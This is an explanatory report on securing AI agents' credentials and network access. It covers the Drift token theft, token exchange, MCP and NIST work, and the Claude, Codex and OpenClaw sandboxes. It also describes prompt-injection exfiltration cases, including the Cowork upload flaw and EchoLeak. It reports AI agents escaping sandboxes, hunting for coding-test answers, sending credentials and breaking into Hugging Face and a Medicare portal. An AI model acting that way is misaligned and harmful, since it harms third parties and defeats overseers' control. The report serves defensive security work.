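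Cancelling unneeded tokens is simpler. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security. Its token was still active in August because the company planned to retire it at the end of the month, after checking that nothing depended on it. By the time Salesforce warned Zscaler, a week after the thefts had ended, the attackers had taken customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Curry said that cancelling the token then "didn't really matter".

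The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email feature, but the tokens' narrow access limited the damage. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on August 9. The tokens worked only for mailboxes that companies had connected to Drift, so they did not give access to unconnected mailboxes at the same company. Elastic, a search-software company, found one exposed email account and no damage to its Salesforce records.

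Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens on August 20. This cut off every customer's connection at once, including those of companies that did not know their tokens had been misused. Cloudflare learned that it was affected three days later. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves, one service at a time.

Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its third-party integrations every week. The attackers were active in its Salesforce records for about four and a half days, so weekly replacement would probably have interrupted them. It would not have stopped an attacker who went straight to the export, which took three minutes, or one who could also get the new credentials from the vendor's store.

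### The same theft through other vendors

From late October 2025, attackers took tokens from Gainsight, which sells customer-management software, and used them to reach its customers' Salesforce records. In June 2026 an attacker calling itself Icarus used the same method through Klue, which sells information about business competitors. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, states that Icarus got in with a service-account credential and took customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), the company disabled Klue's connection on June 17, the same day it marked its Drift advisory resolved.

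The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, is closer to Drift because it too began with an AI product. In June 2025, Context AI, a start-up, had released an office suite in which agents prepared documents and could act in a user's other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but its settings apparently allowed an employee to approve the connection.

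In March 2026 Context AI found an intruder in its cloud environment. It shut the environment down and notified one customer it had identified as affected. It did not learn until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens too. Shutting down the environment had not revoked the tokens, because Google would accept them from anyone until someone revoked them there.

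According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and after that the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached customers' environment variables, which are settings that programs read and often contain passwords and API keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker read only variables without that mark. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026. Neither company reports that an agent did anything wrong.

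Drift's connection had a legitimate purpose and company approval. At Vercel, only one employee had consented to the connection, so a vendor questionnaire would not have caught it. Vercel advises Google Workspace administrators to check whether anyone has used the Context AI app. Administrators can also require approval before employees connect outside apps, though Clinton's warning about unofficial agents applies here too.

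### Token exchange: the Munich payment

Drift's tokens were long-lived, gave broad access and worked for whoever held them. An agent that passes work to other agents can avoid this by getting a new, narrow token for each step. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a program send a token it already holds to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and ask for a different one.

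The request can contain a subject token, which identifies the person for whom the work is done, and an actor token, which identifies the program doing it. The request also specifies where the new token is to be used and which rights the program needs. The server may issue a token that identifies only the person, which the standard calls impersonation. The receiving service then cannot tell the agent from the person, as with the insurance AI agents that work under human adjusters' logins. With delegation, the new token identifies both the person and the program.

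In step 5 of the Munich workflow, for example, the claims agent hands a payment to the finance agent. Suppose an adjuster named Weber is in charge of the Lisbon claim, the hospital bill is €840, and the insurer runs one authorisation server. The time limits in this example are invented.

1. Weber logs in and assigns the claim to the claims agent. The server issues a token with Weber as the person and the claims agent as the actor. It covers this claim only and lasts an hour.
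2. The claims agent needs a payment. It sends the server that token with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token to use with the finance agent. The server checks that claims agents may request payments. It issues a token that lasts five minutes and allows a request for up to €840 on this claim.
3. The finance agent checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the audience, which is the service for which the server issued the token. It cannot forward the token to the payment system, because the payment system accepts only tokens with its own name as the audience. It therefore sends the token to the server with proof of its own identity and asks for another.
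4. The server issues a token for the payment system. Weber is still the person, the finance agent is now the actor, and the claims agent appears behind it as the earlier actor. The token allows one payment of €840 to the account on the customer's file and lasts one minute.
5. The payment system checks the token, makes the payment and records the whole chain.

The audience rule separates the two agents, so the claims agent never holds a token that the payment system would accept, and the server would refuse to issue it one. The first token also includes the one-claim limit, so the Frankfurt database can refuse to look up a second customer.

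The insurer has to write these limits itself. The standard lets a program ask for fewer rights at each exchange, but the server decides what to grant. A server that granted whatever an agent requested would keep a clear record of the exchanges but control the agent's access poorly. Ordinary OAuth rights are also short labels, such as "payments", with no room for an amount. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured details such as the sum and the payee, which is the sort of limit Hardt asks for.

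Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider the person and the current actor, but the list of earlier actors is for information only. The payment system can record that the request began with the claims agent but should not refuse it for that reason. If the insurer wants to refuse such requests, it has to do so at the authorisation server, before the server issues the last token.

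Cancelling a token does not cancel the one exchanged for it either, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. If the fraud team freezes the claim and cancels Weber's first token just after step 2, the finance agent could still exchange the second token in its fifth minute and pay in the sixth. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the time left for such a payment, and a server that checks the claim's status before every exchange would limit it to the last minute.

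Many claims arrive when no adjuster is at work. The agent then acts for the insurer, and there is no adjuster like Weber whose rights could set an upper limit. The insurer would have to set the agent's limit, for instance €500 per claim, and leave larger payments for the morning. Naming an adjuster who has not seen the claim would make the log look complete, but it would be wrong.

### Binding a token to a key

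A thief who copied one of these tokens could still use it until it expired. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, prevents this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. The finance agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key, and the server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.

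With each request to the payment system, the finance agent then signs a short proof that covers the address it is calling, the time, a single-use number and a fingerprint of the token. The payment system checks that the signature matches the key in the token, so a thief with only the token cannot produce a valid proof. A thief who also copies a proof can do little with it, because it is valid for one kind of request to one address, for a short time, and the payment system can refuse a number it has already seen. Mutual TLS, which the Five Eyes agencies recommend, can give the same protection by tying the token to the caller's certificate.

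Bradbury told CyberScoop that this mechanism could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack. That is probably true of tokens copied and used from elsewhere, as these were. But the attackers had been inside Drift's own systems, and Mandiant found that they had taken secrets from environment variables. If Drift had kept its private keys there too, the attackers would have copied both. Keeping a key in security hardware prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the agent's server may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests. The intruder would then have to work from inside the vendor's network, where the vendor has a better chance of noticing.

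Token exchange has a similar weak point. Every chain starts with a credential that lets the agent obtain the others, and a thief who steals it can request as many one-minute tokens as the server will issue. An insurer could keep the starting credential outside the agent's sandbox. It could also use SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks what the program is before issuing that identity, so nobody has to store a permanent password for the agent.

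### MCP and the tokens it forbids

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A company or vendor runs an MCP server in front of each tool, and the agent calls that server. MCP uses OAuth to control who may call a server. Since the protocol's June 2025 revision, a client has to state which server it wants a token for, and a server has to reject tokens issued for any other server.

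The revision also forbids a server from passing the agent's token on to another service. Suppose the insurer puts an MCP server in front of the payment system. If the server forwarded the tokens it received, the payment system would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server, and any program holding one could go to the payment system directly. The server must instead get its own token for the payment system. It can do so by exchanging the agent's token, which keeps Weber's name attached to the request. Using one powerful server account for every request would also comply with the ban, but it would lose Weber's name and recreate the confused deputy.

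Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the protocol alone does not guarantee any of this. The rules ensure only that a token reaches the right server, and do not cover whether the tool should do what the agent asks.

### NIST's agent identity project

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed to test how far existing standards can solve these problems. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products, would run the tests. The standards listed in the paper cover the different parts of the Munich chain fairly well. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, verifies Weber's identity. SPIFFE identifies the agents, OAuth and its extensions pass on the access rights, and MCP connects the agents to tools.

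The paper includes two less familiar standards that would help with the problems in the Drift and frozen-claim cases. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management creates, updates and removes accounts across many services, which could help a company find and remove an agent's access when it stops using a product, as Zscaler had. Next Generation Access Control can change its rules in response to events, so freezing a claim could immediately withdraw the right to pay it. Neither standard stops a stolen token from working unless the service that accepts the token also checks the updated records.

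In the paper, Booth and colleagues put their authorisation problems to the public as questions. Token exchange answers much of the question of how an agent should act on someone's behalf, at least within one company. A harder question is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An access token can't do this reliably, since a hijacked agent can state any intent. They also ask what should happen when an agent gains new tools or combines data from several sources, which is harder too. Weber may be allowed to see a customer's diagnosis and, separately, that customer's employer, but the insurer would not want an agent to compile the two for a thousand people, even though each token used in the task could be correct.

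The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the project. The responses informed the ten tenets that Booth and three colleagues published in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update reports that the tenets would make each agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and make the agent traceable to whoever launched it. To stop a confused deputy, NIST wants to combine delegation, least privilege and fixed access decisions, and to separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try.

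NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet meet every tenet. The tenets will guide demonstrations for both companies and consumers, and NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide containing worked examples. Companies deploying agents now therefore have principles but no tested NIST design to copy. On the narrower problem of token theft, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on September 15 for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. NIST now calls the main project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

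### When the chain reaches another company

Booth and colleagues focused on agents inside a company and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Many real chains fall between these two cases, because a company's agent calls the agent of a supplier it has chosen and pays.

Suppose the Munich insurer hires a payment company in Dublin, which has its own finance agent and authorisation server. The claims agent's token won't work there, since the Dublin server has no reason to accept the Munich server's signature. The companies can fix this by agreeing to trust each other's signatures. Under an OAuth extension from 2015, the Munich server can then sign a short-lived statement, which the claims agent presents to the Dublin server to get a Dublin token. Someone has to set up and maintain that agreement for every such supplier.

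Even with the agreement in place, Weber has no account in Dublin. If the statement identifies her, her name goes into another company's logs, but if it identifies only the insurer, the Dublin company cannot tell which adjuster authorised the payment. A reference number that only the insurer can match to a name would let an investigator trace the payment to her, provided both companies keep their logs long enough for the investigator to combine them.

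The limits on the payment may also be lost. The Munich server can write "€840, once, to the account on file" into its statement, but the Dublin server issues the final token under its own rules. If Dublin's payment system supports only a general right to create payments, the token will not include those limits. The Dublin company might also pass the work to a bank's agent, which the insurer has never assessed. The insurer can forbid this by contract, but its servers cannot block it.

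Warnings also pass slowly between companies. When the fraud team freezes the claim in Munich, the Dublin token remains valid until it expires or someone tells the Dublin company. Okta is promoting IPSIE, a set of common security requirements developed within the OpenID Foundation, under which one service could immediately warn others that an account or token is no longer safe. This would have been useful in August 2025, when Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens but Cloudflare did not know that the notice concerned its own records. IPSIE works only if both companies support it and act on the warnings.

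This work helps explain why companies so often give a supplier a long-lived token and leave it in place, as Drift's customers did. For payments, a simpler option is for the insurer's own payment system to send the Dublin company an order with the amount and account already filled in. The Dublin company would still see the payee's bank details, but its agent would hold no token for the insurer's records that an intruder could steal.

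## Anthropic's Claude products: limiting where an agent can send data

Drift's customers lost records that were already in Salesforce's cloud, so their own egress controls could not stop the loss. A company has more control when its agent runs in a closed environment, because outbound requests then have to pass through a point that someone can guard. Anthropic has built three such environments for its Claude models, one each for Claude Code, Cowork and claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains how each one works and what went wrong.

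Anthropic is writing about its own products here, but it describes several failures in detail, including some that outsiders found. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praised the account because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, with access to files, the command line and the network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93 percent of these requests. Within weeks the company was seeing what it calls approval fatigue, in which people gave each request less attention as they saw more of them.

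The 93 percent figure doesn't prove this by itself. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful developer would approve most requests too. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests got through, which would be a better measure of how well people were checking. In its data, experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to have stopped checking each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That works only if they notice the problem, which gets harder as the agent's commands grow longer and one person supervises several agents.

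Anthropic has since delegated some approvals to a model. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks each command. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and catches roughly 83 percent of "overeager" actions. Because it misses the other roughly 17 percent, Anthropic recommends using auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Training a model to resist prompt injection also leaves a gap. In a benchmark of such attacks run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. A hundred independent attempts at exactly 0.1 percent each would succeed at least once about 10 percent of the time, so attackers could reach 5 or 6 percent by repetition alone, without learning from their failures.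 Anyone could make that many attempts against the Munich insurer by sending it a hundred emails.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. The limit works the same way whether harmful behavior comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models, with no attacker involved, escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Even in cases like these, a sandbox that holds no passwords can't leak any.

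### Three environments

claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. The container uses gVisor, Google software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself. Because the code can't touch the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern was protecting its own systems and keeping customers isolated from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace there and can't access the user's own files.

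Claude Code needs those files, so it uses a sandbox on the developer's machine that relies on the operating system's security features. Claude can read files and write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, reports that it cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

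Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a line of shell code is safe. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses a folder to share with it, and passwords stay in the real computer's password store. Companies can set shared folders to read-only, to full access, or to a mode that lets Claude change files but not delete them, which would prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, at least for files in that folder.

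At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, which it now treats like any other software a user might install. Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that Claude's code can use. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, in local sessions Cowork reads files in shared folders, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers on the user's device, outside the virtual machine, under permission rules that the application enforces.

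| Product | Where code runs | What a hijacked agent could damage | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | That container | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Sandbox on the developer's computer | The project folder | Shell commands that need approval |
| Cowork, local sessions | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The shared folder | Which folder to share |

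The third column describes what should happen when the boundary holds. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported in July that researchers had reached files across a Mac from a local Cowork session. It also reported that Anthropic had issued no direct fix, although newer versions run in the cloud by default.

A sandbox also gives no protection until it is running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a downloaded project before the user confirmed that they trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a settings file in the project could start a program. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait for the user's confirmation before reading project settings.

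### How a request gets out

Suppose Claude Code is testing a program and needs a software package from the internet. The request travels as follows.

1. Claude runs an installer inside the sandbox. The operating system gives the sandbox no direct network connection, only a local channel to a proxy that runs outside it.
2. The installer tells the proxy which site it wants to reach, and the proxy compares the domain with the allowlist.
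3. If the domain is on the list, the proxy opens the connection. If the domain is new, the proxy asks the user. A company can also add its own rules at this point.
4. The package comes back through the same proxy.

The installer is under the same limits as Claude, since the sandbox covers every program Claude starts. The design also avoids the problem of encrypted site names.

Anthropic explains that the network limit and the file limit depend on each other. An agent with an open network could send out any secret it could read. An agent that could change files outside the sandbox could use them to get network access.

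Cowork's cloud sessions have stricter controls. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and for Enterprise customers the sandbox has no network access by default. The sandbox holds only tokens for the current session, which expire within hours. Credentials for connectors, which link the agent to services such as a company's mail, stay on Anthropic's servers, and those servers call the services for the agent.

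The web version of Claude Code handles GitHub in a similar way. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token to a change only after checking that the change is going to the permitted branch. An intruder who copied everything in such a sandbox would get much less than the Drift attackers did.

### A phishing test on Anthropic's staff

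In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attack could succeed through an employee by emailing a colleague what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup, but one step told Claude to send stored cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs.

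This measures how reliably one prompt worked after someone had pasted it in. The test fooled one person, so it doesn't show how many employees would fall for the email, but the model did almost nothing to stop the attack. Anthropic's defences against injection look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had pasted in the instructions. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That seems generous to the model, since a careful contractor might ask why setting up a project requires sending passwords to a stranger.

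Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. The file limits would have to cover reading as well as writing, since the sandbox normally lets Claude read files outside the project. A network allowlist would have blocked the transfer if it did not include the outside address. But Claude Code's proxy asks the user about new domains, and this user had already decided to trust the prompt. An allowlist that only administrators can extend would be safer for staff who regularly get such requests.

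After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the thread so that the company would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through a permitted address

Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to get files out. The user's shared folder contained a file with hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's address.

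Anthropic doesn't name the researcher, but its account matches a report by PromptArmor, an AI security firm, which Willison (2026) described on January 14, soon after Cowork's release. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery of the same weakness in Claude Code to October 2025 and quotes PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" it. If that is right, Anthropic released Cowork, a product for less technical users, already knowing about a way to get data out of it.

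To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own token when it starts, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects an upload that uses the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

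Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain lets the agent use every function that anyone can reach there. For example, allowing Anthropic's address had permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had previously thought of an allowlist as a list of safe destinations.

This makes the Munich insurer's allowlist look riskier. The translation service on the list probably lets customers upload documents, and an attacker could become a customer. A proxy that passed only requests with the insurer's own key would block uploads to an attacker's account. But the insurer would have to decrypt the traffic and work out where each service puts its keys and which functions accept uploads. Anthropic had an easier job because it runs the receiving service and issues the tokens itself.

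A cheaper option is for the insurer to withhold the key from the agent and run a small program that calls the translation service. The agent could send text to that program and get back a translation, and the insurer could remove the service's domain from the agent's allowlist on the proxy. The text would still reach the translation company, but the agent could no longer choose whose account received it.

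Anthropic's second lesson from the failure is to be wary of security software that a company has written itself. In its experience, widely used components such as gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines were dependable, but its own proxy failed. That is a good reason to use established tools where they exist. But no standard tool could have known which token belonged to which Cowork session, so Anthropic had to write the fix itself too.

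### Routes around the allowlist

Cowork's allowlist doesn't apply to web search, web fetch or MCP connections, including Claude's control of the user's Chrome browser, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Even if an administrator sets an empty allowlist, the agent may still be able to search the web and use connected services.

Web search is an exception because the company that runs the model also runs the search. The query leaves by the same route as the prompts, so the customer's proxy has no separate connection to block. Anthropic's documentation for companies that get Claude through another provider makes the same point. A search query can still contain text from a customer's file, but it goes to the provider first, not directly to an attacker.

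Anthropic limits web fetch to addresses that appeared in search results or that the user supplied. This matters because a web address can itself carry data to whoever runs the site. It is less clear whether the customer's own egress settings also apply. The article for Team and Enterprise customers exempts web fetch from them, while the architecture overview describes local web fetches as subject to them. An administrator who depends on either answer should test it.

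The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends turning web search off unless staff need it, and reports that several sources consider this the most effective control. It also warns that Claude acts in the browser with the user's cookies and logged-in sessions, so text injected into a page could steer an agent that already has access to the user's accounts. It adds that Anthropic blocks banking sites by default but not healthcare portals, so an insurer would have to block those itself.

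Cowork applies network settings when a session starts, so later changes to the allowlist don't affect sessions already running. If the Munich insurer removed the translation service from its list at noon, an agent that started work at nine could still use it. The insurer would have to end the session to be sure the agent had lost access. The Five Eyes agencies warn about this kind of stale approval.

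Even tools on an approved list can change. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server does at any time. A trusted service can also contain untrustworthy content, such as a page with injected text on a reputable code-sharing site. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect what tools return before the model reads it. It notes that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised call that worked.

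### Isolation and monitoring

Companies commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch programs, files and connections for signs of an intruder. When corporate customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring software, which could detect only that a virtual machine was running.

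In May 2026 Anthropic offered administrators event logs that they could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. As of June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* also said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, through which companies export records of how staff use Claude.

Both gaps have since narrowed. By the end of September the Compliance API covered Cowork sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads* (2026). More than 100 vendors of monitoring and compliance tools had connected to it, though some of their tools read no conversation content. In November the EDR vendor CrowdStrike (2026) announced that its product could run inside Cowork, and said corporate customers had asked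 for this. Anthropic now offers a beta version that lets customers run their own EDR software in the virtual machine on macOS and Windows.

That works only for sessions on the user's computer. Cloud sessions run outside the company's machines, so its EDR software can't observe them. Suppose an adjuster in Munich wants to use Cowork to sort claims files. A local session lets the security team monitor the virtual machine, but it leaves the agent on a computer that also holds the adjuster's other files. A cloud session has a proxy that the agent can't bypass and a sandbox that is deleted afterwards, but the security team has to rely on Anthropic's records, and Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. On Enterprise plans, cloud sessions are off until an account owner turns them on.

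Better monitoring also creates more copies of sensitive data, as does the logging that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. Local sessions keep their conversation history on the user's computer, where administrators can't centrally delete it, and the Compliance API can send copies to other vendors.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

A healthcare technology company had to solve the same problems with less control over the software. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the company's nine agents, which ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw and used Claude through Amazon's cloud. Maiti works on trust and security at the health-software firm Commure and founded a security company, nFactor, so the paper also advertises an approach.

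The agents began in February 2026 on virtual machines with no firewall and unrestricted outbound access. An audit on March 11 found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 credentials in its command-line start-up file, including a GitHub token and keys to the AI model service. Any program on that machine could also read its settings file, which held all the agent's stored credentials. A second machine's settings file was readable in the same way, and the third machine had another model-service key in its start-up file. The company fixed all four problems the same day but left several less serious findings open, including stray files that held tokens.

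The paper shows how easily these credentials accumulate when an agent needs a key for every service it uses, though it doesn't report that anyone stole them. This happened at a company that was already tightening its security. Two days before the audit, the company had released its third and most secure version of the machines, which filtered some web traffic and logged outbound connections but still had no per-agent allowlist.

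Maiti's design moves the credentials into a separate container, an isolated environment that runs beside the agent's own. The agent sends a request to this container, which adds the credentials, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. The container can also limit the size and number of requests. A hijacked agent could still send requests through the container, but it could not copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

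The design also gives each type of agent its own allowlist:

- Research and development agents can reach the AI model, GitHub and Linear, a project-tracking service.
- Operations agents can reach the model, Slack and Telegram.
- The agent that audits the others can reach the model, the fleet's machines and the cloud provider's information service.

These lists would stop an injected instruction from making a research agent post on Telegram. But GitHub, Slack and Telegram each serve many accounts, and the lists don't restrict which accounts the agents may use. The separate container doesn't fully solve this, because Kubernetes, which would run the containers, applies network rules to a group of containers as a whole, and the agent and its credential container belong to the same group. An agent that found an outsider's key in a document could therefore use it to contact GitHub directly, and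 the files left Cowork in a similar way. The company would need a check like Anthropic's, or a way to force all traffic through the credential container.

The lists also need upkeep if they record IP addresses, since cloud services rotate these. Maiti suggests updating the lists regularly or using software that follows the domain names automatically. An outdated list can block a service that the agents need, or let them reach whoever has taken over an old address. Developers also need temporary exceptions to try new services, and someone has to remove these later. Speed is a smaller problem. Maiti estimates that gVisor, which the design also uses, adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes between half a second and three seconds to answer.

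It is unclear how much of this the company was running, because Maiti describes the design as deployed in the summary but later calls the Kubernetes version the "current migration target". Maiti also claims that the design counters nine of eleven failures that researchers had observed in other OpenClaw agents. Maiti bases this claim on matching each failure to a defence, and doesn't report replaying the failures against the new system.

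The auditor, which the company named Tony, was also an AI agent. It had remote access to all nine machines, so an attacker who took it over could reach the whole fleet. The company limited Tony's account and sent its activity to logs that Tony couldn't alter. Maiti acknowledges that these measures don't resolve the problem and suggests ordinary scanning software or separate systems for finding and fixing faults. Most of the March findings were keys in known files and files with loose permissions, which ordinary scanners can detect without an AI model that might be hijacked.

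### Practice at OpenAI

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex can reach expected sites without asking, can't reach sites on a blocked list, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set requirements that users can't override. OpenAI also uses a second agent to approve low-risk requests, so people see fewer of them. This resembles Anthropic's auto mode and has the same weakness, which is that a model can misjudge a request.

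OpenAI's sample settings show how easily an allowlist becomes broad. They permit every address under openai.com, which is convenient but also allows the use of any function those addresses offer. Another setting forces Codex to log in to OpenAI's own company account, but it doesn't check which account's key a program might use when it contacts a permitted address.

Two other choices reduce how much access the agent needs while it works. The cloud version of Codex has a set-up phase that can use the network to install specified software before the agent starts work, so a company can allow downloads without leaving the same access open for the rest of the task. For staff use, OpenAI also restricts web search to stored copies of pages, so Codex does not contact the sites itself.

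OpenAI combines ordinary endpoint monitoring with Codex's own logs, which record users' prompts, tool results and each connection that the proxy allowed or refused. If the endpoint software reports that a program read an unusual file, the logs can show whether the user asked for that. An AI agent does a first review, and the security team then reviews its analysis.

These controls applied to coding work, and OpenAI's research systems turned out to be less well protected. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models reached the internet through a package-download service they were allowed to use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The service had its own internet access, so permission to use it allowed more than installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls designed to prevent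 a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI is also continuously testing these boundaries with simulated attacks. A company with a smaller budget could start by listing the services its agents can use that have wider network access than the agents do.

Outbound limits also protect third parties. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and notified the government on September 10. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)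 reports that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet.

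## Leaks from agents that run in a vendor's cloud: three cases of 2025

A company's own proxies and monitoring software help little with a hosted agent, because most of the agent's traffic never passes through the company's equipment.

Suppose an employee asks a hosted agent to summarise the day's email. The employee's browser sends the question to the vendor. The agent reads the mailbox through a connector, using an access token that the employee or an administrator approved earlier, so the messages travel from the mail provider's servers to the agent vendor's. If the agent looks something up on the web, the vendor's servers send that request too. Only the question and the finished answer cross the company's network, so even a proxy that decrypts both cannot inspect what the agent reads and sends in between.

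In 2025 security researchers reported three flaws that let an outsider plant text and extract data from an agent running in a vendor's cloud. The vendors have since fixed all three. In two cases the employee's browser made the request that carried the data out, and in the third the vendor's server did. Who could have noticed the leak depended largely on where that request came from.

### EchoLeak: a relay at a permitted address

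To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches their mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security research group, steered Copilot with one email from an outside address. The employee did not have to open the email. If they asked Copilot about a related subject, it fetched the email along with the genuine documents. Anything in the model's input could then leak, including the earlier conversation and the retrieved files.

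Microsoft had several defences in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed the email, which read like an ordinary message to a colleague. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The last defence was a Content Security Policy, a list of the addresses from which a browser may load a page's images. The list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own domains, so the browser would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server. But a Teams address on the list would fetch outside pages on request. The browser requested an image through that address, with the stolen data inside the request, and Microsoft's server forwarded the data to the attacker.

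In the Cowork leak, the attacker had an account at the permitted service, whereas here the permitted service acted as a relay to any address on the internet.

A company that decrypted its employees' traffic could have recorded the browser's request, which would have looked like normal use of Teams. Only Microsoft could have recorded the onward request to the attacker. The Teams address in Aim's demonstration appears to belong to Microsoft's European servers, so a rule that kept traffic inside the EU would have allowed the browser's request, the only one the customer could inspect.

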